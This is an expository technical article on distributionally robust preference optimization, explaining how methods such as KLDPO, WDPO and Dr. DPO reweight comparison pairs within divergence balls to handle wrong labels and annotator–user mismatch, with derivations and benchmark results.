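# Distributionally Robust Preference Optimization: Reweighting Comparison Pairs Within a Divergence Ball

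## Comparison pairs, wrong labels and divergence balls

Distributionally robust preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on human judgements, some of which are wrong or come from people unlike the model's later users. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over a dataset of judgements, so every judgement counts equally. The robust methods minimize the loss over a reweighted version of the dataset, in which some judgements count more than others, and they limit how far the reweighted version can be from the original. Most of this work dates from 2024 or later. It combines two older lines of research, preference training of language models and distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research about making decisions that hold up when the underlying probabilities are uncertain.

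### From a comparison to a loss

Preference optimization trains a model on comparison pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. Suppose the prompt is a request to summarize an article, and one response is three plain sentences while the other is two dense paragraphs. If the annotator prefers the shorter response, the label records only that preference, without a score or a reason.

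To learn from such labels, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y), the reward, and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Only the gap in reward matters. A gap of zero gives a coin toss, and a gap of 2 gives the better response about an 88% chance. Labels are therefore random in this model even when nobody makes a mistake. If six annotators in ten favour the short summary, four labels in ten will favour the long one, and all ten are honest.

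The older way to use these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to the labels, then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The derivation, which Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, is short. For a given reward, the best model under the RLHF objective is

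π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the penalty for straying from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only a difference of two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term Z(x) cancels. What is left is the margin,

m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

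with y_w the winner according to the label and y_l the loser. The margin measures how strongly the trained model, relative to its reference, favours the labelled winner. It is negative when model and label disagree.

DPO minimizes the average over all pairs of the pair loss ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). At m = 0 the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the margin grows, and for very negative margins it rises almost in a straight line. Reversing a label changes the sign of the margin, and the effect on the loss is simple:

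ℓ(−m) = log(1 + e^m) = log(e^m (1 + e^(−m))) = ℓ(m) + m.

So reversing a pair's label raises its loss by exactly its margin, m. A pair with margin 2 has a loss of 0.13, which rises to 2.13 if its label is reversed.

The slope of the loss matters as much as its height because the slope determines how strongly a pair affects the model during training. The slope at margin m is −σ(−m), so its magnitude is 0.12 for a pair with margin 2 and 0.88 for a pair with margin −2. Plain DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that contradict the model, even without any added robustness.

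### What a wrong label does

The flip rate ε is the probability that a label is the reverse of the true preference. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that the DPO loss treats every label as reliable, so it reinforces the wrong preference when a label is wrong. Once the model has learned the right preference from similar pairs, a flipped pair has a strongly negative margin. The slope of the loss is nearly at its steepest there, so the flipped pair gets close to the maximum weight in the gradient.

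Let p be the probability that the true preference is for y₁, and p̃ the probability that the recorded label is for y₁. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show that, with plentiful data, wrong labels shift the best margin under the DPO loss (measured towards y₁) from log(p/(1 − p)) to log(p̃/(1 − p̃)). If labels flip at the same rate ε in both directions, p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). For example, if p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, then p̃ = 0.74 and the best margin drops from 2.20 to 1.05. Rearranging the formula for p̃ gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so uniform flips at a rate below one half move every preference towards a tie but never reverse one. Given enough data, the model still ranks the responses correctly, but with a smaller margin.

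Real training sets are finite, and a large model can fit individual errors. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large, a small older language model, on a film-review task after swapping the winner and loser in random pairs. With 10% and 30% of labels reversed, the model moved away from its reference model more slowly over one pass through the data, and its reward lagged correspondingly. With 40% reversed, it performed far worse than a model trained on clean labels, and lowering β did not close the gap.

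Annotators do not err uniformly, although uniform flips are easy to simulate. Instance-dependent noise is label error whose probability varies with the example. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) study reward models that score one response at a time. They name some likely causes of this noise: people tire over complex responses, and language-model judges favour verbose answers that are factually wrong. They write the expected loss on an example as the loss against the true label, weighted by 1 − ε, plus the loss against the wrong label, weighted by ε. For DPO, the identity above reduces that sum to ℓ(m) + εm, where m is now the margin towards the true preference. Label noise therefore penalises each unit of that margin by ε, and under instance-dependent noise ε is larger for some pairs than for others.

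How much harm this does depends on where the errors fall. Errors near ties are fairly mild, because the two responses are almost equally preferred. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated similar noise in labels that record which of two comparisons expresses the stronger preference, reversing those labels more often when the strengths were close.

Errors that follow a feature such as length or style are worse than random ones. Qu and colleagues allow a different flip rate in each direction, so that p̃ = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p), where ε₀ is the chance that a true preference for y₁ is recorded as one for y₂, and ε₁ is the chance of the reverse. Suppose y₁ is the short summary, p = 0.6, and careless annotators favor longer summaries, so that ε₀ = 0.4 and ε₁ = 0.1. Then p̃ = 0.40, the best margin changes from +0.41 to −0.41, and the model learns to prefer the long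 summary. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

Nobody knows the true error rates of the common public preference datasets. Using Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, Pan and colleagues estimated 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. A true rate near 50% would make the labels almost uninformative, so the highest estimates probably include a good deal of honest disagreement.

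### Balls around the data

Let P be the distribution that gives each of the n training pairs probability 1/n, and let θ stand for the parameters of the model. Ordinary training minimizes E_P[ℓ], the average loss. Distributionally robust optimization replaces the average with a worst case:

minimize over θ the maximum over Q in B(P) of E_Q[ℓ],

where B(P) is a set of distributions around P. One can picture an adversary who sees the model and then picks the Q in the set on which it does worst. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe the purpose as protection against a gap between the training data and the environment in which the model later operates, whether the gap comes from a small sample or from a real change in the population.

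The usual choice for B(P) is a divergence ball, the set of all Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius η. Most of the methods for comparison pairs measure the distance with an f-divergence. Write w for the weight of a pair, its probability under Q divided by its probability under P, so that weights average 1 and an untouched pair has w = 1. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

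D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

Three choices of f are common. The last two columns of the table give the divergence when one pair gets all the weight, for n pairs and for two pairs.

| Divergence | f(w) | All weight on one of n pairs | All weight on one of 2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | w log w | log n | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | n − 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | ½ × the absolute value of w − 1 | 1 − 1/n | 0.5 |

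A radius of 1 therefore has quite different effects in the three cases. On a large dataset, a chi-squared ball of radius 1 allows only moderate reweighting overall, while a total variation ball of the same radius allows any reweighting.

KL and chi-squared balls contain only reweightings of the existing pairs. A pair absent from the data has probability zero under P, so giving it any probability under Q would require an infinite weight w. The divergence would then be infinite too, because f grows faster than w for both KL and chi-squared. For total variation, f grows only in proportion to w. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that a total variation ball therefore includes distributions that give probability to pairs outside the data, unless one restricts Q to the observed pairs, as most authors do.

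Because of this limit, reweighting cannot correct a wrong label. If a dataset contains the two summaries once, with the label reversed, reweighting can raise the pair's weight or lower it, even to zero, but it cannot add the correctly labeled pair.

A Wasserstein ball instead limits how far probability must be moved to turn P into Q, under a chosen distance between points. It therefore includes distributions in which the points themselves have changed, for example to a slightly different response or, if the chosen distance allows it, a reversed label. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that this is an advantage because KL-type balls leave out too many relevant distributions. Applying a Wasserstein ball to comparison pairs requires defining a distance between texts.

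### The worst case in a KL ball

Finding the worst Q looks like a search over n weights, one for each pair. For the KL ball it reduces to a search over a single positive number τ, the temperature. Let Q_τ be the distribution whose weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/τ):

w = exp(ℓ/τ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

For any other distribution Q on the same pairs, log(Q/Q_τ) = log(Q/P) − ℓ/τ + log Z. Averaging both sides under Q and multiplying by τ gives

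τ KL(Q‖Q_τ) = τ KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[ℓ] + τ log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Hence, for every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ η and every τ > 0,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τη + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)].

The left side does not involve τ, so the bound holds for whichever τ makes the right side smallest. It remains to show that some Q reaches it. Equality needs Q = Q_τ and KL(Q_τ‖P) = η. At a very high temperature Q_τ is almost P, and as τ falls towards zero Q_τ piles up on the pairs with the highest loss, while its divergence from P rises continuously. Some τ therefore makes the divergence exactly η. (If η is too large for that, the adversary can put everything on the highest-loss pairs, and the bound approaches their loss as τ goes to zero.) The result is the KL dual:

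sup of E_Q[ℓ] over KL(Q‖P) ≤ η  =  inf over τ > 0 of { τη + τ log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] }.

*Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) derives it for general distributions by treating τ as a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence. In practice, developers often choose τ directly and ignore η. The term τη is then a constant and does not affect training.

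Exponential weights are specific to the KL ball. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) shows that in the chi-squared ball, the worst-case loss is at most the mean loss plus √η times the standard deviation of the losses. The bound is exact when the weights 1 + √η × (ℓ − mean)/(standard deviation) are all non-negative, and a pair's weight then increases linearly with its loss. In the restricted total variation ball, the adversary moves a fraction η of the probability from the lowest-loss pairs to the highest-loss pair. All three balls produce pessimistic reweighting, which raises the weight of high-loss pairs.

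The opposite is optimistic reweighting: choose the Q in the ball with the lowest expected loss. No new derivation is needed. Applying the dual to −ℓ and changing the sign gives

inf of E_Q[ℓ] over KL(Q‖P) ≤ η  =  sup over τ > 0 of { −τη − τ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/τ)] },

with weights proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ). Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, use a slightly more general form of this formula to train classifiers on data with wrong labels.

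For example, if one comparison pair has a loss of 0.1 and another has a loss of 1.0, their margins are about 2.25 and −0.54, so the model agrees with the first label and disagrees with the second. At τ = 0.1, the pessimistic weights are in the ratio exp(1) to exp(10), or 1 to about 8,100. Scaled to average 1, they are about 0.0002 and 1.9998.

| Temperature τ | Pessimistic weights | Optimistic weights | Matching radius η |
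|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.96, 1.04) | (1.04, 0.96) | 0.001 |
| 1 | (0.58, 1.42) | (1.42, 0.58) | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.69 |

At τ = 10 neither version differs much from plain DPO, whose average loss here is 0.55. At τ = 0.1 each discards half the data. The pessimistic version trains only on the disputed pair and has a loss of 1.0, while the optimistic version ignores that pair and has a loss of 0.1. Blanchet and colleagues show that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the weighted sum of the pairs' separate gradients, so each weight scales its pair's effect on training.

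### A pair to learn from, or a label to distrust

According to Blanchet and colleagues, which half ought to go depends on when the mismatch arises. If it arises after training, because users turn out to differ from annotators, the developer has to choose a model beforehand and prepare for the worst case, which leads to the min–max problem. If errors entered the data before training, the developer can try to undo them by searching near the observed data for a cleaner distribution. This is a min–min problem and belongs to robust statistics, the older study of estimation from contaminated samples. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) draws the same contrast between worst-case formulations, which emphasize large losses, and optimistic ones, which suppress them.

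*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) objects to pessimism because a worst-case distribution magnifies the influence of outliers, which a statistician with corrupted data wants to limit. Birrell and Ebrahimi make the same objection about mislabelled examples. The argument for pessimism is that some outliers reflect the preferences of a small group of people. If the model serves that group badly, its few pairs will have high losses. Raising their weight is a way to give them more influence on training, whereas optimistic reweighting would drop them first.

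The pair with loss 1.0 may reflect an unusual but sincere preference that the model hasn't yet learned, or a tired annotator may have clicked on the longer answer. The loss is the same in both cases. Researchers disagree on whether to learn from a high-loss pair or distrust its label. KLDPO, the KL-ball method of Xu and colleagues, raises the weight of such a pair, while Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, lowers it.

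## Raising the weight of high-loss pairs

Pessimistic reweighting is meant to protect users whose preferences differ from those of the annotators. Developers collect comparison pairs once, from one set of annotators, but Xu and colleagues point out that users differ from those annotators by region, demographic group and manner of speaking, and that tastes drift over time. In their example, someone writes that they feel stressed at work. One response offers sympathy and suggests taking breaks, while the other recommends setting priorities and talking to a manager. If most annotators prefer sympathy, DPO learns to favour it, and the model then serves a more practical population badly. Pessimistic reweighting instead trains the model for the population it would serve worst among those still close to the annotators.

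Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection to averaging in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. A response that some people love and others detest can have the same average win rate as one that nearly everybody finds acceptable, so training on averages cannot distinguish them. They replace the average with a convex risk measure, a formula from mathematical finance that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The worst-case loss over a divergence ball is one such measure. Their method has a language model compete against itself under a preference model and gives extra weight to the opposing responses that beat it. It shares an aim with the methods below, but it does not reweight a fixed set of comparison pairs.

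### KLDPO, step by step

KLDPO reweights each batch of pairs to the worst case in a KL ball, using a temperature τ in place of the radius. Xu and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs for GPT-2 and 128 for larger models. A training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the pair loss ℓᵢ of every pair in the batch.
2. Give each pair its worst-case weight qᵢ, proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), with the weights rescaled to sum to one (a softmax of the losses).
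3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ qᵢℓᵢ.

Large training runs split each batch across several processors. Weights computed from one processor's few pairs would be very noisy, so the implementation first gathers the losses from all processors.

Reweighting within each batch weakens the adversary because it can move weight between pairs in the same batch but not from an easy batch to a hard one. In a batch of 128, no pair can get more than 128 times its ordinary weight.

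A single comparison that many annotators have judged shows what the weights do to the model. Suppose seven in ten prefer the sympathetic response, and let m be the margin towards it. Their labels have loss ℓ(m) and the other three in ten have loss ℓ(m) + m, so the pessimistic weights favour each dissenting label by a factor of exp(m/τ). The weighted gradient is zero when

0.7 σ(−m) = 0.3 exp(m/τ) σ(m).

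Since σ(−m)/σ(m) = e^(−m), the solution is

m = τ/(1 + τ) × log(0.7/0.3).

DPO corresponds to a very large τ and gives a margin of 0.85. At τ = 1, KLDPO halves the margin to 0.42, so the model still favors sympathy, but less strongly. This lowers the loss on the dissenting labels from 1.20 to 0.93 and raises the loss on the majority's labels from 0.36 to 0.50. At τ = 0.005 the margin would be 0.004, practically a tie.

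Xu and colleagues used that last temperature on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. It makes the weights very sensitive to loss. If two pairs differ in loss by 0.02, the one with the higher loss gets exp(0.02/0.005) = e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the other. With a gap of 0.05, it gets about 22,000 times the weight.

The losses in those runs were also unusually close together, because β was only 0.01. The margin is m = βh, where h is the gap between the two log-probability ratios. Early in training all losses are near 0.69 and the slope of the loss is about −½, so the weights are roughly proportional to exp(−βh/(2τ)). With β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, this is exp(−h). A few pairs can still dominate a batch, because a loss gap of 0.02 corresponds to a difference of 4 in h, which is modest for responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

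### Penalizing steep losses, and total variation

WDPO, the second method of Xu and colleagues, uses a Wasserstein ball, in which the adversary alters the pairs themselves. Finding the worst alteration directly is impractical. For a small ball and a large dataset, however, the worst-case loss is close to

average loss + c × (average of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²)^½,

where ∇_z ℓ is the gradient of the pair loss with respect to the input z, and c plays the part of the radius. A steep gradient means that a slight change to the text could raise the loss a good deal. Nobody can differentiate with respect to a word, so WDPO uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

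The implementation also drops the square root, which is unstable when each processor holds only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues justify this with the inequality √x < x for x > 1, but when the average squared gradient is below 1, the substitute penalty is weaker than the original.

By the chain rule, the squared gradient of the loss is σ(−m)² times the squared gradient of the margin. The penalty therefore tends to be largest for pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, the same pairs to which KLDPO gives more weight. It penalizes sensitivity to small changes in those pairs but does not account for the possibility of a reversed label. WDPO needs a second gradient computation at every step. Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to train it at 8 billion parameters, so they trained only KLDPO and DPO at that size.

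Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation balls for both DPO and RLHF. They describe their goal as robustness to a shift in prompts, but their DPO objective takes its maximum over distributions of whole comparison pairs, and the algorithm solves for one weight per pair in each batch. Their reward-model training works the same way. Only the final stage of RLHF limits the shift to prompts, because the current model writes the responses at that stage.

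Reweighting pairs differs from reweighting prompts when a dataset contains several pairs for the same prompt. An adversary that reweights pairs can raise the weight of the one with the highest loss, while an adversary limited to prompts must treat them all alike. In a total variation ball of radius 0.2, the highest-loss pair alone gains a fifth of the batch's weight.

### Known groups

If the developer knows which population each pair came from, the adversary can be restricted much further. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, divide the data into K groups, which may be countries, demographic groups or topics, and solve

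minimize over θ the maximum over α of Σ α_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g and the weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. There is no radius, so the adversary may put all the weight on one group. But it cannot choose among the pairs within a group.

During training, the algorithm draws a pair and multiplies its group's weight by an exponential of the pair's loss, which is scaled up for small groups because their pairs are drawn less often. It then rescales all the group weights and takes a gradient step proportional to the group's new weight. Groups with a history of high losses gradually gain influence. Ramesh and colleagues also include the group in the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers, whereas KLDPO produces one compromise for everyone.

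Their main test used survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the winner and another answer, picked at random, was the loser. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. Over five random seeds, the robust version improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The algorithm raised the weights of the two countries on which the model was least accurate before preference training.

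Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They also warn that guarding against the worst group can be too conservative and lower average performance, so they propose a parameter that balances worst-group and average performance. Xu and colleagues assume no record of groups, arguing that one dataset often mixes several populations, so their adversary has only the losses as evidence of disagreement.

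### What the guarantees cover

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters of KLDPO and WDPO shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/4) in the number of pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. This error is the distance between the parameters fitted to n pairs and those the same method would reach with unlimited data from the same annotators, so it does not measure how well the model suits new users. The robust objective protects those users because its worst-case loss is an upper limit on the average loss in any population inside the ball.

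The proofs rely on two main assumptions. The first is a log-linear model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for fixed features ψ and bounded parameters θ. This resembles fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model. The second is coverage, which requires the feature differences between the two responses to vary by at least a set amount in every direction under every distribution in the ball. Xu and colleagues call this second assumption moderately restrictive.

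The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For DPO, the gradient at the true optimum is of order n^(−1/2), and because the curvature of the loss is bounded below, the parameter error is of the same order. In the robust problem, the worst distribution changes with the parameters, so that argument fails. Xu and colleagues instead bound the error in the loss, which is also of order n^(−1/2). The same curvature bound makes the squared parameter error at most proportional to the error in the loss, so the parameter error is of order n^(−1/4). They leave a faster rate as an open question.

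Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, reach the faster rate with a different loss. Their method, DRO-REBEL, generates fresh responses during training, scores them with a reward model, and fits differences in log-probability ratio to differences in reward by least squares. For KL and Wasserstein balls, they prove a squared parameter error of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The parameter error is therefore of order n^(−1/2), as for ordinary DPO. Their introduction claims the same rate for KLDPO and WDPO, but their discussion and conclusion only conjecture it for DPO losses, so the question that Xu and colleagues left open remains open.

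Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the earlier proofs. Xu and colleagues show that the estimated loss is accurate at any one fixed θ, then apply this result to a θ fitted to the same data. That step requires the loss to be accurate at all θ at once. Sahu and Wells supply the missing argument for their own loss. The slow rate is unchanged, but the bound now grows with d. A similar repair would probably work for KLDPO.

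In practice, the constant in the KLDPO bound is a bigger problem than the rate. The constant contains exp(L/τ_min), where L is an upper limit on the pair loss and τ_min is the lowest temperature the theory allows. The loss is 0.69 when the model equals its reference, so at a temperature of 0.005 this factor is at least e¹³⁸, or about 10⁶⁰, and no dataset is large enough to make the bound informative.

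### Tests under a shift in preferences

The evidence for these methods is therefore mainly experimental. In the simplest test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs of short completions labelled with a reward of 0.1 × anger + 0.9 × fear, using scores from an emotion classifier. They measured the average reward as the weight on anger rose from 0 to 1. DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as anger gained weight, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed fairly level. A second version, which multiplied the scores instead of adding them, gave the same pattern. Sahu and Wells repeated both versions and describe the advantage of KLDPO and WDPO over DPO as modest. Their own method with a chi-squared ball was the steadiest.

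The second test used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 objectives. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on labels from two equally weighted objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated it on five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and an overall score. They did this for three pairs of training objectives, and KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five evaluation objectives each time.

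In the third run, the training objectives were correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five evaluation objectives, and the robust methods beat DPO on those two as well. This is surprising for methods meant to protect against distribution shift. DPO minimizes the average loss on its own training distribution, so training against an adversary can only raise that loss. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than robustness to shift, perhaps from less overfitting.

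Mandal and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, on two outside datasets (HHH and MT-Bench), and, for reward models, on the RewardBench test suite.

| Radius η | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, same source | DPO, HHH | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
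| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

At a radius of 1.0, the adversary puts the whole weight of each batch on a single pair, yet DPO still became more accurate on data from the training source, which preference shift cannot explain. The reward models gained 0.6 points at a radius of 0.2, mostly from reasoning tasks, but fell to about chance accuracy at larger radii. Mandal and colleagues attribute the drop to the very large class of shifts that a large radius covers.

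Horwitz and colleagues likewise report better safety scores with no significant drop in the average win rate. Robustness may not reduce average performance in such cases, or the ordinary baselines may have had room for improvement unrelated to distribution shift.

Xu and colleagues used their largest models in their third test. For each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset, they sampled ten responses, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the best response with the worst. They then tested the trained models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks covering instruction following (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multistep reasoning over stories (MuSR) and broad knowledge (MMLU).

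| LLaMA model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO, c = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
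| 3B, WDPO, c = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO made large gains in instruction following at every model size, and in mathematics on the two larger models. With the 8B model and τ = 0.01, IFEval rose from 0.62 to 0.75, but MuSR fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Most of that loss came from stories in which the model has to work out where a character would look for an object. The score on those stories dropped from 0.40 to 0.26.

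Most questions in these benchmarks have correct answers, so the scores measure general ability more than fit to a new population. Oddly, after DPO the 8B model solved only 3% of the mathematics problems, while the 1B model solved 8%, which suggests that DPO damaged the larger model or the format of its answers. The leaderboard table has no row for the models before preference training, so we can't tell whether KLDPO improved the 8B model or only harmed it less than DPO did.

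Sahu and Wells trained on labels of the same kind and tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements not used in training. The 8B model had a positive margin on 72.9% of pairs with DPO, 74.2% with WDPO and 75.4% with KLDPO, with reported uncertainties of about 1.5 points. Their least-squares loss without an adversary reached 75.0%, so replacing the DPO loss helped about as much as making it robust. Adding a chi-squared adversary raised this to 78.0%.

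### The mislabelled pair

The usual objection to pessimism is that it magnifies errors in the data. KLDPO gives a mislabelled pair exp(m/τ) times the weight it would have with the right label, where m is the model's margin towards the true preference. Suppose one label in ten is wrong and the model has reached m = 2 on every pair. Even at τ = 1, where the reweighting is mild, the wrong labels then carry 45% of the total weight. At τ = 0.1 they carry practically all of it. In the earlier example, if the three dissenting annotators in ten clicked on the wrong response by mistake, KLDPO still halves the margin, without benefiting anyone.

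The leaderboard results do not rebut this objection. Each label in that dataset marks the best of ten responses against the worst, as judged by ArmoRM, so barring ties no label was wrong by ArmoRM's standard, and the wide gap in quality left few close calls. A high loss therefore nearly always meant that the model had something to learn. Frequent mislabelling of the highest-loss pair in a batch could explain why the reward models collapsed in the total variation experiments, but DPO trained on the same 400,000 pairs did not collapse, which counts against that explanation.

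The best reply from those who favour raising the weight of high-loss pairs is that label error is a different problem. Xu and colleagues assume that every label is sampled from the annotators' actual preferences, so a label that the model contradicts is evidence of real disagreement. They note that Wu and colleagues, who apply the same mathematics to mislabelled pairs, do not address users who differ from the annotators. On this view, the developer should clean the labels, or obtain them from a consistent judge, before guarding against shift.

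Reweighting known groups gives some protection against wrong labels even without cleaning the data, because one wrong label hardly changes a group's average loss. A group with careless annotators would still get more weight. KLDPO lacks this protection because it weights each pair individually. It suits a developer who trusts the labels but doubts that the annotators resemble the users, though many preference datasets give reason to doubt the labels too.

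## Lowering the weight of pairs the model contradicts

KLDPO relies on trustworthy labels. Dr. DPO (Distributionally Robustifying DPO) is for datasets in which some labels are wrong, and it gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts.

Wu and colleagues distinguish pointwise noise, where the responses themselves are poor, such as film reviews full of meaningless chatter, from pairwise noise, where the label ranks the worse response above the better one. They argue that plain DPO can already handle pointwise noise, because a smaller β lets the model move further from a reference model trained on poor text. When they trained the reference model only on low-quality reviews, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. A smaller β did not repair the damage from randomly swapped labels, which is the problem Dr. DPO addresses.

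A developer who knew the flip rate could correct the loss for it, but Wu and colleagues object that estimating the rate takes a lot of computation and may miss complicated patterns of error. Dr. DPO requires the developer to set a temperature but not to know the flip rate.

### One changed line

DPO code ends by averaging the pair losses. Dr. DPO replaces that average with

L = −τ log E[exp(−ℓ/τ)],

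where E is the average over the pairs and τ is the temperature, which Wu and colleagues write as β′. This is the optimistic KL dual at a fixed temperature, without the constant term in η. The change takes one line of code and almost no extra computation. They recommend τ = 1 as a default, and describe 0.5 as conservative and 2 as more tolerant of risk. In their tests, Dr. DPO with τ = 1 beat DPO at every flip rate from 0 to 40%.

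Since ℓ = −log σ(m), the exponential simplifies to exp(−ℓ/τ) = σ(m)^(1/τ). Here σ(m) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so the loss depends on a kind of average of these probabilities. DPO maximizes their geometric mean. At τ = 1, Dr. DPO maximizes their arithmetic mean, and the pessimistic KL objective behind KLDPO maximizes their harmonic mean. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.37 to the recorded labels of two pairs, the harmonic mean is 0.52, the geometric mean 0.58 and the arithmetic mean 0.64.

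The choice of mean matters most when the model assigns a label a very low probability. A single probability near zero can greatly lower a geometric mean, so fitting that label improves DPO's objective a lot. One label can lower an arithmetic mean over n pairs by at most 1/n.

The gradient is

∇L = −E[w σ(−m) ∇m], with w = σ(m)^(1/τ) / E[σ(m)^(1/τ)].

The DPO factor σ(−m) is large when the model contradicts the label, while the weight w is small. As the temperature τ falls, weight moves to pairs that the model already ranks as labelled, whose σ(−m) is small. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that lowering τ therefore reduces an upper bound on the size of the update.

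### A best case presented as a worst case

Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimizing against worst-case pairs. Their starting point is

maximize over Q in B(P): E_Q[log σ(m)].

But log σ(m) is the log-likelihood of the label, which is −ℓ. The Q that maximizes its expectation has the lowest expected loss in the ball, so Dr. DPO is optimistic. Training is therefore a min–min problem, not the min–max problem of KLDPO.

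Their toy example shows the same thing. It has two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, the same losses as in the earlier two-pair example, and the second pair has a flipped label. With equal weights the log-likelihoods sum to −1.1. At τ = 0.1 the weights are about 2 and 0, and the sum rises to −0.2. Wu and colleagues conclude from this increase that the new weights qualify as a worst case. But a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss, so the new weights reduce the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2. Wu and colleagues also stipulate that the second label is flipped, which a low log-likelihood doesn't show, because any pair with a negative margin has a log-likelihood below −0.69 whether its label is right or wrong.

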